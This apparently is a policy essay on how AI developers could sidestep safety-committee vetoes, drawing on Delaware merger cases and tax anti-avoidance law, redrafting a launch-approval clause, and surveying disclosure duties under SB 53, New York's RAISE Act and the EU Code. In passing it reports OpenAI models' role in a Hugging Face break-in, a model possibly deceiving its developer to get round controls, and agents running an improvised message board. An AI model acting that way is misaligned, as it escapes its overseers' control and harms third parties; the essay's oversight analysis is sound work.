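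Owners of preferred stock are paid before ordinary stockholders but usually have few votes. Many therefore negotiate a veto, known as a class vote, over changes that would harm them, and the company writes it into its charter. Delaware law has separate procedures for charter amendments and mergers, and a merger can convert preferred stock into something less valuable. If the veto mentions only amendments, the company may be able to use a merger to make a change that the owners could have vetoed as an amendment.

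The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Warner Communications Inc. v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc.* (1989) concerned Warner's merger with Time. Chris-Craft, through a subsidiary, owned all of one series of Warner's preferred stock. Warner needed the consent of two-thirds of that series to "amend, alter or repeal" its charter in a way that hurt the series. Warner conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that the merger would hurt it. Chancellor William Allen still held that Chris-Craft had no vote, because the merger itself caused the harm by converting the series into Time stock, and any change to Warner's charter was a formality that followed. Another clause gave the series a vote on certain mergers, which suggested to him that the drafters had considered mergers and deliberately gave the series no vote on the others.

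Avatex went further than Warner. In April 1998 it created a subsidiary called Xetava, and the next day it announced that it would merge into the subsidiary. Xetava would then rename itself Avatex, and the preferred stock would become common stock. But one series of the preferred stock had a veto over any "amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter that harmed that series, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

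The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998) that those last six words gave the series a vote. The word "consolidation" was especially useful because every old company disappears in a consolidation, leaving no surviving charter to amend, so the phrase had to cover a charter that vanished. Another series of Avatex stock, whose terms lacked the phrase, had no such vote. The investors had also argued that Avatex was trying to do indirectly what it could not do directly, but the court declined to examine the economic substance of the merger.

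Four years later, the credit card company Juniper Financial needed $50 million, and only CIBC, the Canadian bank that controlled it, would provide the money. Juniper first considered amending its charter to create a new class of senior stock. When it realised that earlier investors could block the amendment, it arranged to change the charter through a merger with its own subsidiary. The whole deal would cut those investors' share of the company from about 29% to 7%, and their priority claim in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million.

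Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had invested $25 million, asked a court to stop the deal. Juniper had promised a class vote before it would "authorize or issue" senior stock, and Benchmark argued that the method should not matter. Vice Chancellor John Noble of the Delaware Court of Chancery called this argument "appealing and rational" but thought it would probably fail at trial (*Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, 2002). The drafters could have used the Avatex phrase but had not, and he was reluctant to create uncertainty where the Supreme Court had set out a consistent approach. Juniper also had a strong practical case, because it expected to go into liquidation without the money, which would have left Benchmark with almost nothing.

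Noble did find that one later step, issuing the new shares, needed a vote under the plain meaning of "issue". But CIBC, the buyer of those shares, had a right to waive many of the earlier investors' votes, and he thought the waiver would probably hold. A safety veto should therefore specify who can waive it, and that should not include management.

A vague catch-all phrase does not solve the problem. In *Sullivan Money Management v. FLS Holdings* (1992), the veto covered changes made by amendment "or otherwise", but the court held that this phrase did not include mergers. New methods also keep appearing. In 2024, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a voting threshold in the charter of Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, did not apply when the company proposed to convert from a Delaware to a Nevada corporation.

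Courts require preferred stockholders' special rights to be explicit, but they might read a safety veto more generously. They can also intervene when someone uses a legal power for a bad purpose, as in *Hollinger*. The Avatex and Benchmark rulings didn't address such claims. But a committee that relies on one has to prove motive in court while the model is already in use.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

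OpenAI's rules have produced a similar dispute. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the risk and safeguards for each rating. For this rating, one entry is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which applies to "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions.

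The list attaches no other condition to this item. According to the risk description beside it, a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls and also has a "Long-range Autonomy capability" (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) could undermine the company's handling of every other risk.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that a High rating for cybersecurity is enough to require the safeguard, and that OpenAI therefore launched the model without protections it had promised. OpenAI reads the two columns together, so that the safeguard is necessary only when a model has both abilities. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI admits that the wording is "ambiguous" and says it had only recently noticed.

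The text supports the Midas Project's reading more than OpenAI's, though not overwhelmingly. A separate table in the Framework already covers long-range autonomy, and suggests reporting on misalignment safeguards if the model is also rated High in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity rule adds little to that. The Avatex court rejected an interpretation partly because it gave the word "consolidation" no effect. On the other hand, readers would naturally assume that a safeguard addresses the risk printed next to it.

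OpenAI's reading also depends on a condition it could not test properly. The company acknowledged that it had no robust evaluation for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI thought the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks.

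OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it went ahead because it had no evidence that the model had the ability. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

The Midas Project alleged that the launch broke California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported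 that OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard was again in question. OpenAI had promised to clarify the wording in a later version, but Not For Private Gain found in September that the Framework had not changed since April 2025.

Either of these sentences would have settled the matter:

> A model that OpenAI rates High for cybersecurity needs these safeguards before large-scale internal use, whether or not it has long-range autonomy.

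> A model needs these safeguards before large-scale internal use if OpenAI rates it High for cybersecurity and it has long-range autonomy. If OpenAI cannot reliably test for autonomy, it must assume that the model has it.

The second version uses OpenAI's meaning, but it would still have required the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. When nobody can measure whether a condition is met, the wording needs to include a default assumption, because otherwise the company that wants to launch will choose its own.

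### Redrafting the sample clause

The clause "No frontier model shall be released without the prior approval of the Committee" can be rewritten to address these cases. The numbers in the new version are illustrative.

The new version uses "must" and "must not" because permissive verbs leave little to enforce. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life. A company could assess a model only once without breaching that sentence.

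#### Labels, new versions and internal use

> *Before:* "No frontier model shall be released"
>
> *After:* The Company must not let anyone outside it use a model without the Committee's written approval, whatever the Company calls the model or the launch. Each approval must state who may use the model, how many people may use it, and how the Company can withdraw it. The Company needs a new approval to go beyond those limits, or to give the model new abilities, new tools or weaker safeguards. It also needs approval before first running a new model outside an isolated test environment.

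This wording removes the arguments about what counts as "frontier" or "released". Like California's definition of deployment, it depends on whether outsiders have access, but it has no general exception for launches the company describes as evaluation. Approval for 5,000 testers would not cover two million users, and approval to run a model on the company's own servers would not cover publishing its weights, which the company could not later withdraw. Its last sentence requires one decision about internal use, when the model can first affect real systems, and leaves ordinary research runs to staff.

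#### Launches in instalments

> *Before:* There is no rule on linked steps.
>
> *After:* 2. The Committee must judge linked steps as one. Steps are linked if the Company was already committed to the later ones when it took the first, if it planned them to reach a single result, or if one would make little sense without the others.

Without this paragraph, a company could run 20 separate trials with 5,000 users each and reach 100,000 people. It could also get a chatbot approved while already planning to connect it to customers' bank accounts a month later, then present the connection as a minor update.

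American courts use much the same three tests in tax cases, under the step transaction doctrine. The test of a single planned result is the broadest. Every model is in some sense a step towards the next, so the committee should apply this test to a particular launch, not to the company's whole research programme.

#### Affiliates and partners

> *Before:* The clause uses "shall be released" without naming who releases the model.
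>
> *After:* 3. The Company must not do through anyone else what it may not do itself, whether by licence, joint venture, merger, transfer of staff or assets, or otherwise. A launch by an affiliate counts as the Company's own. The Company must not supply a model to any other partner unless the partner agrees in writing to wait for the Committee's approval before outsiders use the model, to keep equivalent safeguards, to lose access if it breaks these terms, and to impose the same terms on anyone it supplies.

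An affiliate here is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A venture in which the developer owns 30% is probably not an affiliate, but the written terms would still bind it as a partner. These are called flow-down terms because each company passes them to the next. They would have required Microsoft to wait before testing GPT-4 on the public in India.

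The wording follows the Avatex model by listing specific methods and then adding "or otherwise" to cover methods nobody has thought of. However, the paragraph can't change existing contracts. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models run until 2032, and OpenAI would need Microsoft's agreement to add conditions to them.

#### Late or incomplete files

> *Before:* "the prior approval"
>
> *After:* 4. The Committee has 30 days to decide, starting when its staff confirm that the file is complete. The staff must name anything missing within five working days of receiving the file. A complete file contains every result from the tests the Committee chose, run on the version the Company intends to launch. If the Committee does not decide in time, the Company must not proceed.

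Management no longer gains anything by sending the file shortly before a launch, because a late file just delays the decision. It also can't show the committee only the best of ten results, or test one version and ship another.

The committee could still block a model by never meeting. OpenAI's Framework lets leadership act alone if the SAG stalls. A less drastic answer is to let management ask the full board to order the committee to meet and give written reasons, but not to approve the model itself. The committee would then have to refuse openly to block the model.

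#### Promised launch dates

> *Before:* There is no rule on announcements or contracts.
>
> *After:* 5. Before the Committee approves a model, the Company must not announce a launch date for it or promise it to anyone by a particular date, unless the promise expressly depends on that approval.

Suppose again that a company's contracts with partners add $90 million to the cost of delaying a launch. If every contract made delivery depend on the committee's approval, a refusal would breach none of them, and most of that cost would disappear. Some pressure would remain, because partners would still be disappointed.

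#### Changes to the committee

> *Before:* "the Committee"
>
> *After:* 6. Unless the Committee consents, no one may appoint or remove a member, cut its budget, or change this clause or the safety standards it applies, whether by amendment, merger, reorganisation or otherwise. No change applies to a model already under review. Only the Committee may waive a requirement of this clause.

The ban on changing the rules for a model under review may be the most useful sentence in the paragraph. The company can still revise its standards for honest reasons, but it no longer benefits from revising them just to get one model launched.

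The rest of the paragraph lets the committee control its own membership, so the committee could become complacent or hard to hold to account. An exception should allow a court or an attorney general to remove a member for misconduct. If the paragraph is only a board resolution, the board can try to repeal it, so it belongs in the charter or in a contract that the board can't change without an outside party's agreement. At OpenAI, California's attorney general is entitled only to advance notice of such a change.

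#### Room for genuine trials

> *Before:* The wording was "No", with no exceptions.
>
> *After:* 7. The Company may run a trial without a vote if it gives the Committee five working days' notice, names no more than 500 users, monitors how they use the model, can switch the model off at once, and ends the trial within 60 days. All trials of a model count towards the same 500 users. The Committee may stop a trial at any time. This paragraph does not apply if the Company has rated the model High or Critical, or cannot rule out either rating.

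This is a safe harbour, an exception for companies that meet fixed conditions. It keeps most of the tests for a genuine stage but replaces the vote with notice and a power to stop the trial. If 500 users have 20 sessions each without a serious failure, the company can be fairly confident that the rate of serious failures is below 3 in 10,000 sessions, which is useful evidence for the committee's first vote.

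Management may well run trials with exactly 500 users, but it gains little from this, because the committee knows about each trial and can end it.

### Adding a general anti-avoidance clause

These seven paragraphs deal with methods that people have already used or can easily imagine. An anti-avoidance clause applies a rule to arrangements designed to escape it, judged by their effect:

> 8. The Company also needs approval for any other arrangement that has substantially the same effect as one covered by paragraphs 1 to 6, if a reasonable person who knew the purpose of this clause would have asked the Committee first.

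Tax law has the longest experience with this approach. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Evelyn Gregory, who wanted to pay a low rate of tax when she took valuable shares out of a company she owned. She created a second company, passed the shares through it and dissolved it within a week. The court accepted that she had followed the wording of the law on reorganisations but ruled that she should be taxed as if the second company had played no part. The Delaware court could have looked at Xetava in the same way and chose not to, so a drafter who wants a judge to consider substance should say so explicitly in the text.

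In 2010 Congress wrote the tax doctrine into law. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. The penalty for failing is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. Britain's 2013 general anti-abuse rule is narrower. It covers only arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before applying it.

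Bank regulation offers a closer model for a safety veto. The Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, largely bans banks from short-term trading for their own profit but permits activities such as hedging. If a regulator reasonably believes that an activity "functions as an evasion", including by abusing a permitted activity, it must hold a hearing and then order the bank to stop. For AI, the equivalent abuse would be a "trial" that the company is using to sell the model. An order to stop is also a more suitable remedy than a fine, at least if the company can still withdraw the model.

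The Volcker rule also shows how a specific test can go wrong. In 2013 regulators presumed that a bank holding a position for less than 60 days was trading for its own short-term profit, unless the bank could show otherwise. They dropped the presumption in 2019 because it caught too many ordinary trades. A general clause can adapt to such cases, but staff can apply a fixed number without legal advice. A veto therefore needs both kinds of rule. The specific rules should settle nearly every case and give a judge something to compare unusual arrangements with.

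### Objections

The main objection to paragraph 8 is uncertainty. An engineer can count 500 users but can't be sure what a reasonable person would have brought to the committee, so cautious staff may ask about everything. If a company makes 400 changes to its models in a year, and staff ask about each one, the committee's part-time members will spend 800 hours answering at two hours per question. Noble's worry about unsettling a predictable area of law applies here too.

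A quick ruling in advance would reduce this burden. The committee's staff could answer routine questions within two working days and refer perhaps one in twenty to the members, who would spend 40 hours a year on them. The company could rely on the answer if it had described the step accurately.

A committee might also use the clause to extend its own power. Prices, partnerships and hiring affect how people use a model, and a committee that disliked the company's strategy could call any of them avoidance. Paragraph 8 therefore applies only to arrangements with substantially the same effect as those the specific paragraphs cover. The committee should also have to give a safety reason each time it uses the clause. If it overreaches, it may invite a legal challenge that weakens its other powers.

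A more serious objection is that delay can itself be unsafe. A company that finds a flaw in its safeguards should not have to wait 30 days to fix it, so the clause needs an express exception for changes that only strengthen safeguards or restrict access. Staff would still have to judge whether a fix qualifies, because one that blocks one kind of attack may make another easier.

Delaying a launch can also do commercial harm. Juniper could plausibly argue that the investors' veto would destroy the company and leave them with nothing. An AI developer that is running out of money could make the same argument, and if it collapsed, its models and staff might go to a less careful company. This is a reason for the committee to decide quickly and perhaps to approve a narrower launch, but it is a weak reason to let management decide alone, because a company in financial trouble has an especially strong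 motive to ignore a risk.

#### Who decides doubtful cases

If management decides whether paragraph 8 applies, the clause adds little protection. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which interprets the Preparedness Framework and confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. If the committee decides, it rules on the extent of its own powers. An outside arbitrator would be more neutral but may not understand the technology or be available in time.

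A workable compromise is for the committee to decide first and the company to wait, with a right to a ruling within 14 days from an arbitrator both sides chose before any dispute arose. This favours the committee in the short term, which makes sense because holding back a harmless model for two weeks costs money and delays its benefits, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once people have copied them. The case for waiting is much weaker for a small trial that the company can switch off in a minute.

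### Routes that no wording closes

The committee's power to demand every test result doesn't cover tests that nobody thought to run, and its members may fail to understand the results they receive. Paragraph 1 also depends on isolation working. It would not have required a vote on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI intended them to run in isolation.

No clause can stop staff from resigning together or joining a partner, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. The committee can keep its seats and budget and still conclude that a refusal would destroy the company. A clause also can't take back copies of a model the company has already published, or bind a rival that builds something similar.

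Someone has to enforce the clause. Benchmark sued because it had $25 million at stake and could pay for lawyers. A member of a safety committee has no investment to protect and may have no budget for a lawsuit or clear right to bring one. The clause should give the committee its own lawyers at the company's expense and a right to seek an emergency court order. Even then, committee members would need to learn about the launch in time and be willing to sue the organisation they serve.

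## Disclosure rules that bring circumvention to light

Nobody can enforce a veto without learning that a company has circumvented it. The table shows how long outsiders took to learn of the episodes with known dates. Several of these were leaks, gaps or rushed reviews rather than circumvention, but they give an idea of how quickly such information reaches outsiders.

| Episode | Happened | Became public | How | Delay |
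|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT launched without the board's knowledge** | 30 November 2022 | May 2024 | Former director's interview | 18 months |
| **GPT-4 tested in India** | November 2022 | June 2024 | Former employee, through the press | About 18 months |
| **GPT-4o's tests squeezed into about a week** | May 2024 | July 2024 | Anonymous staff, through the press | 2 months |
| **New leader for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group** | February 2025 | April 2025 | Company's answer to a reporter | 2 months |
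| **Gemini 2.5 Pro released without a safety report** | 25 March 2025 | By 2 April 2025 | Reporters noticed | 8 days |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex released without a disputed safeguard** | 5 February 2026 | February 2026 | System card, then a watchdog | Days |
| **Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview** | 7 April 2026 | Late April 2026 | Press | 2 weeks |
| **OpenAI agents' improvised message board** | From 12 May 2026 | 5 August 2026 | Press and OpenAI researchers | 12 weeks |
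| **Break-in at Hugging Face** | About 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Victim; OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July | About 5 days |
| **SSC's two formal requests for delay** | Not published | 12 May 2026 | Testimony in a lawsuit | Up to 20 months |

The median of the nine known delays is about two months, more than twice as long as OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra. The news came out within about two weeks when people outside the company could see that something was wrong, but took two months or more when only insiders could. Microsoft did not confirm the India test until April 2026, 41 months after it happened.

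The true delays are probably longer, because the table can't include episodes that are still secret. Recent delays may also look short because only the episodes that emerged quickly are known so far. An episode from January 2026 that takes 18 months to emerge won't be known outside until the middle of 2027.

Only the GPT-5.3-Codex problem first became public in a document the company published without outside prompting. California had begun requiring such documents a month earlier, although OpenAI had already been publishing them.

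### Reporting duties now in force

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI also has duties under its agreements with two attorneys general.

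| Duty | Deadline | Who gets the information | Route it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53:** report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of deployment | The public | Misleading labels, early supply to partners |
| **SB 53:** reasons for a material change to the safety framework | Within 30 days | The public | Rewriting the rules |
| **SB 53:** summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | A state office, in confidence | Internal use |
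| **SB 53:** report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A state office, or the emergency authorities | Internal use |
| **SB 53:** concerns that staff raise anonymously | At least every quarter | The company's officers and directors | Withholding evidence |
| **EU Code:** model report | By the EU launch, with up to 15 working days more for the full version | The European Commission's AI Office | Misleading labels, missing tests |
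| **EU Code:** updated model report | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The AI Office | Upgrades after approval |
| **OpenAI's agreements:** report on its mission | At least once a year | The public | Any, if OpenAI covers it |

#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the report at deployment to summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Sending a model to a partner can count as deployment unless the partner is mainly helping to develop or evaluate it, so the report may be due months before the partner's launch.

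The report doesn't have to identify who approved the model. A company could fully comply with the law without mentioning that its safety committee had refused the same model a month earlier, or had never voted on it. Similarly, the duty to explain changes to the framework would expose a lowered threshold but not a replaced committee member, unless the framework covered the committee's membership.

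The information on internal use goes to California's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from public records requests. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed, late in the process, a requirement to publish these assessments. The law expressly lets the office pass incident reports and staff complaints to the Legislature or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

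Few incidents qualify as "critical", because most of the definition requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Nobody was reported hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on whether its models had "deceived" the company, and whether a test of hacking skill was designed to elicit deception. Both points are arguable. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general is investigating the incident and that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such demands can obtain records that routine reports would not contain.

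Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The Legislature cut this maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. If a company would lose $40 million by delaying a launch, a $1 million fine is 2.5% of what it saves by going ahead. The fine matters mostly because it comes with publicity and an investigation.

OpenAI has asked California's governor to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. An auditor could check whether a launch went to the committee, if instructed to do so.

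#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies much of SB 53, including the public reports and the 30-day rule for framework changes.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter in several ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, whereas in California the developer sets it. The office can also send those summaries to other government bodies.

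New York will also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them and to renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. This could expose an attempt to move a model to a new company, but a licence that leaves ownership unchanged would not require a renewal.

The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million. Unlike SB 53, the final text has no section protecting whistleblowers. But the new office can consider further publication requirements, so it might be able to make developers publish their committees' decisions without a new law.

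#### The European Union

Under the EU Code, a company must justify in its model report its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. The report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, is a public summary of the longer safety framework the Code requires.

The six-monthly update matters because a committee may have approved only the first version of a model. A company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the company has already judged acceptable. The last exception can also excuse the company from bringing in outside evaluators.

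This exception saves work on minor variants, but it also gives companies a reason to describe an upgrade as modest. OpenAI made a similar argument when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The Code at least requires the company to be able to defend the comparison to the AI Office. A safety committee could ask to see that comparison before launch.

European penalties are much larger than American ones. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. The Code also sets short deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. However, neither the fines nor the deadlines depend on whether the company obeyed its own safety committee.

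#### Could federal law remove the state duties?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law by itself. A court or Congress would have to do that. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

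Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House version from June. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that a Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models. By the end of that month, Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI risks before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

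The Senate's approach would give someone outside the company a veto, which management could not weaken by replacing committee members. But the government would still need to know which models existed and what the tests had found. If Congress repealed the state reporting duties without replacing them, the new veto would depend on what companies chose to disclose.

### OpenAI's report on its mission

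OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require its for-profit corporation to publish a report, at least annually, that demonstrates progress towards its mission. The company completed its restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the same time in 2026. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not published one by early September, and there was no public sign of it by mid-November. OpenAI may not have missed the deadline, since it may have published the report with little notice or may read "annually" as once in each calendar year.

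It is therefore unclear what, if anything, the report will cover about the SSC. The duty to demonstrate progress doesn't obviously require OpenAI to list the times a committee obstructed its plans. OpenAI could write at length about medical research and charitable grants and leave out the committee.

Not For Private Gain has proposed a more demanding report, which would detail the SSC's powers and resources and cover what OpenAI told the committee about earlier security incidents. It also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The answer would help show how far the committee's remit extends, because a military contract can change who uses a model and for what without any new release.

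The attorneys general already know more than the public because OpenAI's leaders must meet with them regularly. Not For Private Gain notes that nothing about the frequency or content of those meetings is public. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) claimed that the concessions Bonta had secured would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety. The California Attorney General's office could test that claim by asking at each meeting for a list of launches that did not go to the SSC.

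### What investors find out

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its main risks in a prospectus, as Anthropic had to in 2026. Investors can sue if the prospectus contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that the law required it to include. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

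Disclosure to investors reveals vetoes better than it reveals circumvention. If a committee blocks a flagship model, the company may lose enough sales that it has to explain the loss. But investors lose nothing when management gets around the committee and releases the model on time, unless an accident follows.

A listed company can also stay silent about many things. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the main rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. A company that advertises its safety committee's independence therefore takes on more legal risk than one that never mentions the committee.

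If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must normally disclose this within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. Changes to the charter or bylaws usually have the same deadline. These rules could expose an attempt to remove a safety committee's members or powers.

The disclosure rules cover only the listed company's own directors and documents. Axon was already listed when nine members of its AI ethics board resigned in 2022, but the rules didn't cover their resignations because they weren't directors. If OpenAI's corporation lists its shares, the rules won't cover a resignation by Kolter or Christiano, who sit only on the nonprofit's board. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are in a similar position unless they are also directors.

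A listing could still reveal how much power the SSC has. Companies generally have to file important contracts with major shareholders alongside a prospectus. The SSC's approval right comes from a contract between the corporation and the nonprofit, which is a major shareholder, so OpenAI would probably have to file that contract, perhaps with some passages redacted.

### Better records

None of these duties requires a developer to publish what its safety committee decided. A public log could fill that gap, but a log of vetoes alone would miss circumvention, because a company that gets round a committee leaves no veto to record. The log should therefore list every step that gives new people access to a model, including those that management did not take to the committee. A few invented entries show how it could work:

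| Date | Step | Committee vote? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 March** | Trial of Model A with 400 users | No: small trial, committee notified | Ended 20 April |
| **25 April** | Public launch of Model A | Yes | Delayed 30 days for more tests |
| **2 May** | Copy of Model A sent to a partner | No: lawyers advised that no vote was needed | Partner launched 9 May |
| **12 June** | Launch of Model B without outside testing | Yes | Committee waived the requirement |

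The entry for 2 May is the most useful because it would prompt someone to ask why a partner could launch a model two weeks into the committee's 30-day delay. The committee's staff should keep the log, since management would otherwise decide which steps belonged in it. Outsiders could compare the log with the company's product announcements and ask about any launch missing from the log.

A log can't show whether a committee is any good, because a long run of approvals can have innocent or worrying explanations.

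#### Signed statements

Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States have had to certify financial reports personally. Wilfully certifying a false report can lead to up to 20 years in prison. A company could ask for a similar signature before each safety vote:

> I have given the Committee every result from the tests it chose. I know of no other result that could reasonably change its decision.

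SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whether public or not, so a false certificate to a committee could break the law if it concerned that kind of risk. But the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and an executive who hasn't been told about a bad result can sign honestly. The people who ran the tests should therefore sign for their own parts, with space to record any disagreement. A refusal to sign would also be useful information for the committee.

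#### Direct access for staff

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a person with authority over them about a serious danger. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

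SB 53's quarterly reports may not reach everyone on the SSC, because the developer at OpenAI is the corporation, while the SSC belongs to the nonprofit. Read literally, the law doesn't entitle Kolter or Christiano to the reports, though other SSC members who also sit on the corporation's board should receive them. The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and lawmakers removed protection for contractors. A software engineer who notices that a launch has skipped review may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

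Quarterly reporting also means that if an employee raises a concern the day after a report, the directors may not hear of it for three months. OpenAI could fix most of these problems without a new law by sending each complaint to the SSC within a day and promising that anyone who works there, including contractors, may contact the committee's members directly. The committee would need staff to sort the messages, because some will be mistaken or will concern ordinary workplace disputes.

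### Objections to disclosure

Companies can reasonably object that a log would give away trade secrets, since rivals could learn from an entry about an unreleased model what is coming and when. The company could use code names and publish each entry when the model launches or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The attorney general could see entries immediately, since 90 days is long enough for a company to launch a model and replace it. SB 53's redaction rules would also work here. They let a company black out trade secrets in its published documents, but the company must keep the full version for five years and, where possible, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

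Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. If a committee delays a model because testers found a way around the model's safeguards, publishing the details could help attackers, particularly if the flaw affects models already in use. The public entry could give only "security" as the reason, while the details go to the attorney general or outside assessors. A company could overuse that label, so someone outside management should check a sample of these entries.

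The hardest objection to answer is that committees will stop writing things down. If members expect their words to become public, they may settle difficult questions by phone and keep minutes that say almost nothing. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee provides some evidence. In 1993 its members learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the committee began publishing them with a five-year delay. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that less experienced members then came better prepared and took less part in open debate, but judged the overall effect positive.

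A log gives a safety committee less to fear than published transcripts do, because it records the decision but not who argued for what. The company could still try to avoid the log by leaving a decision unrecorded. A rule could bar anyone outside the company from using a model until the log has an entry for it, so that a missing entry would be a reason to stop the launch.
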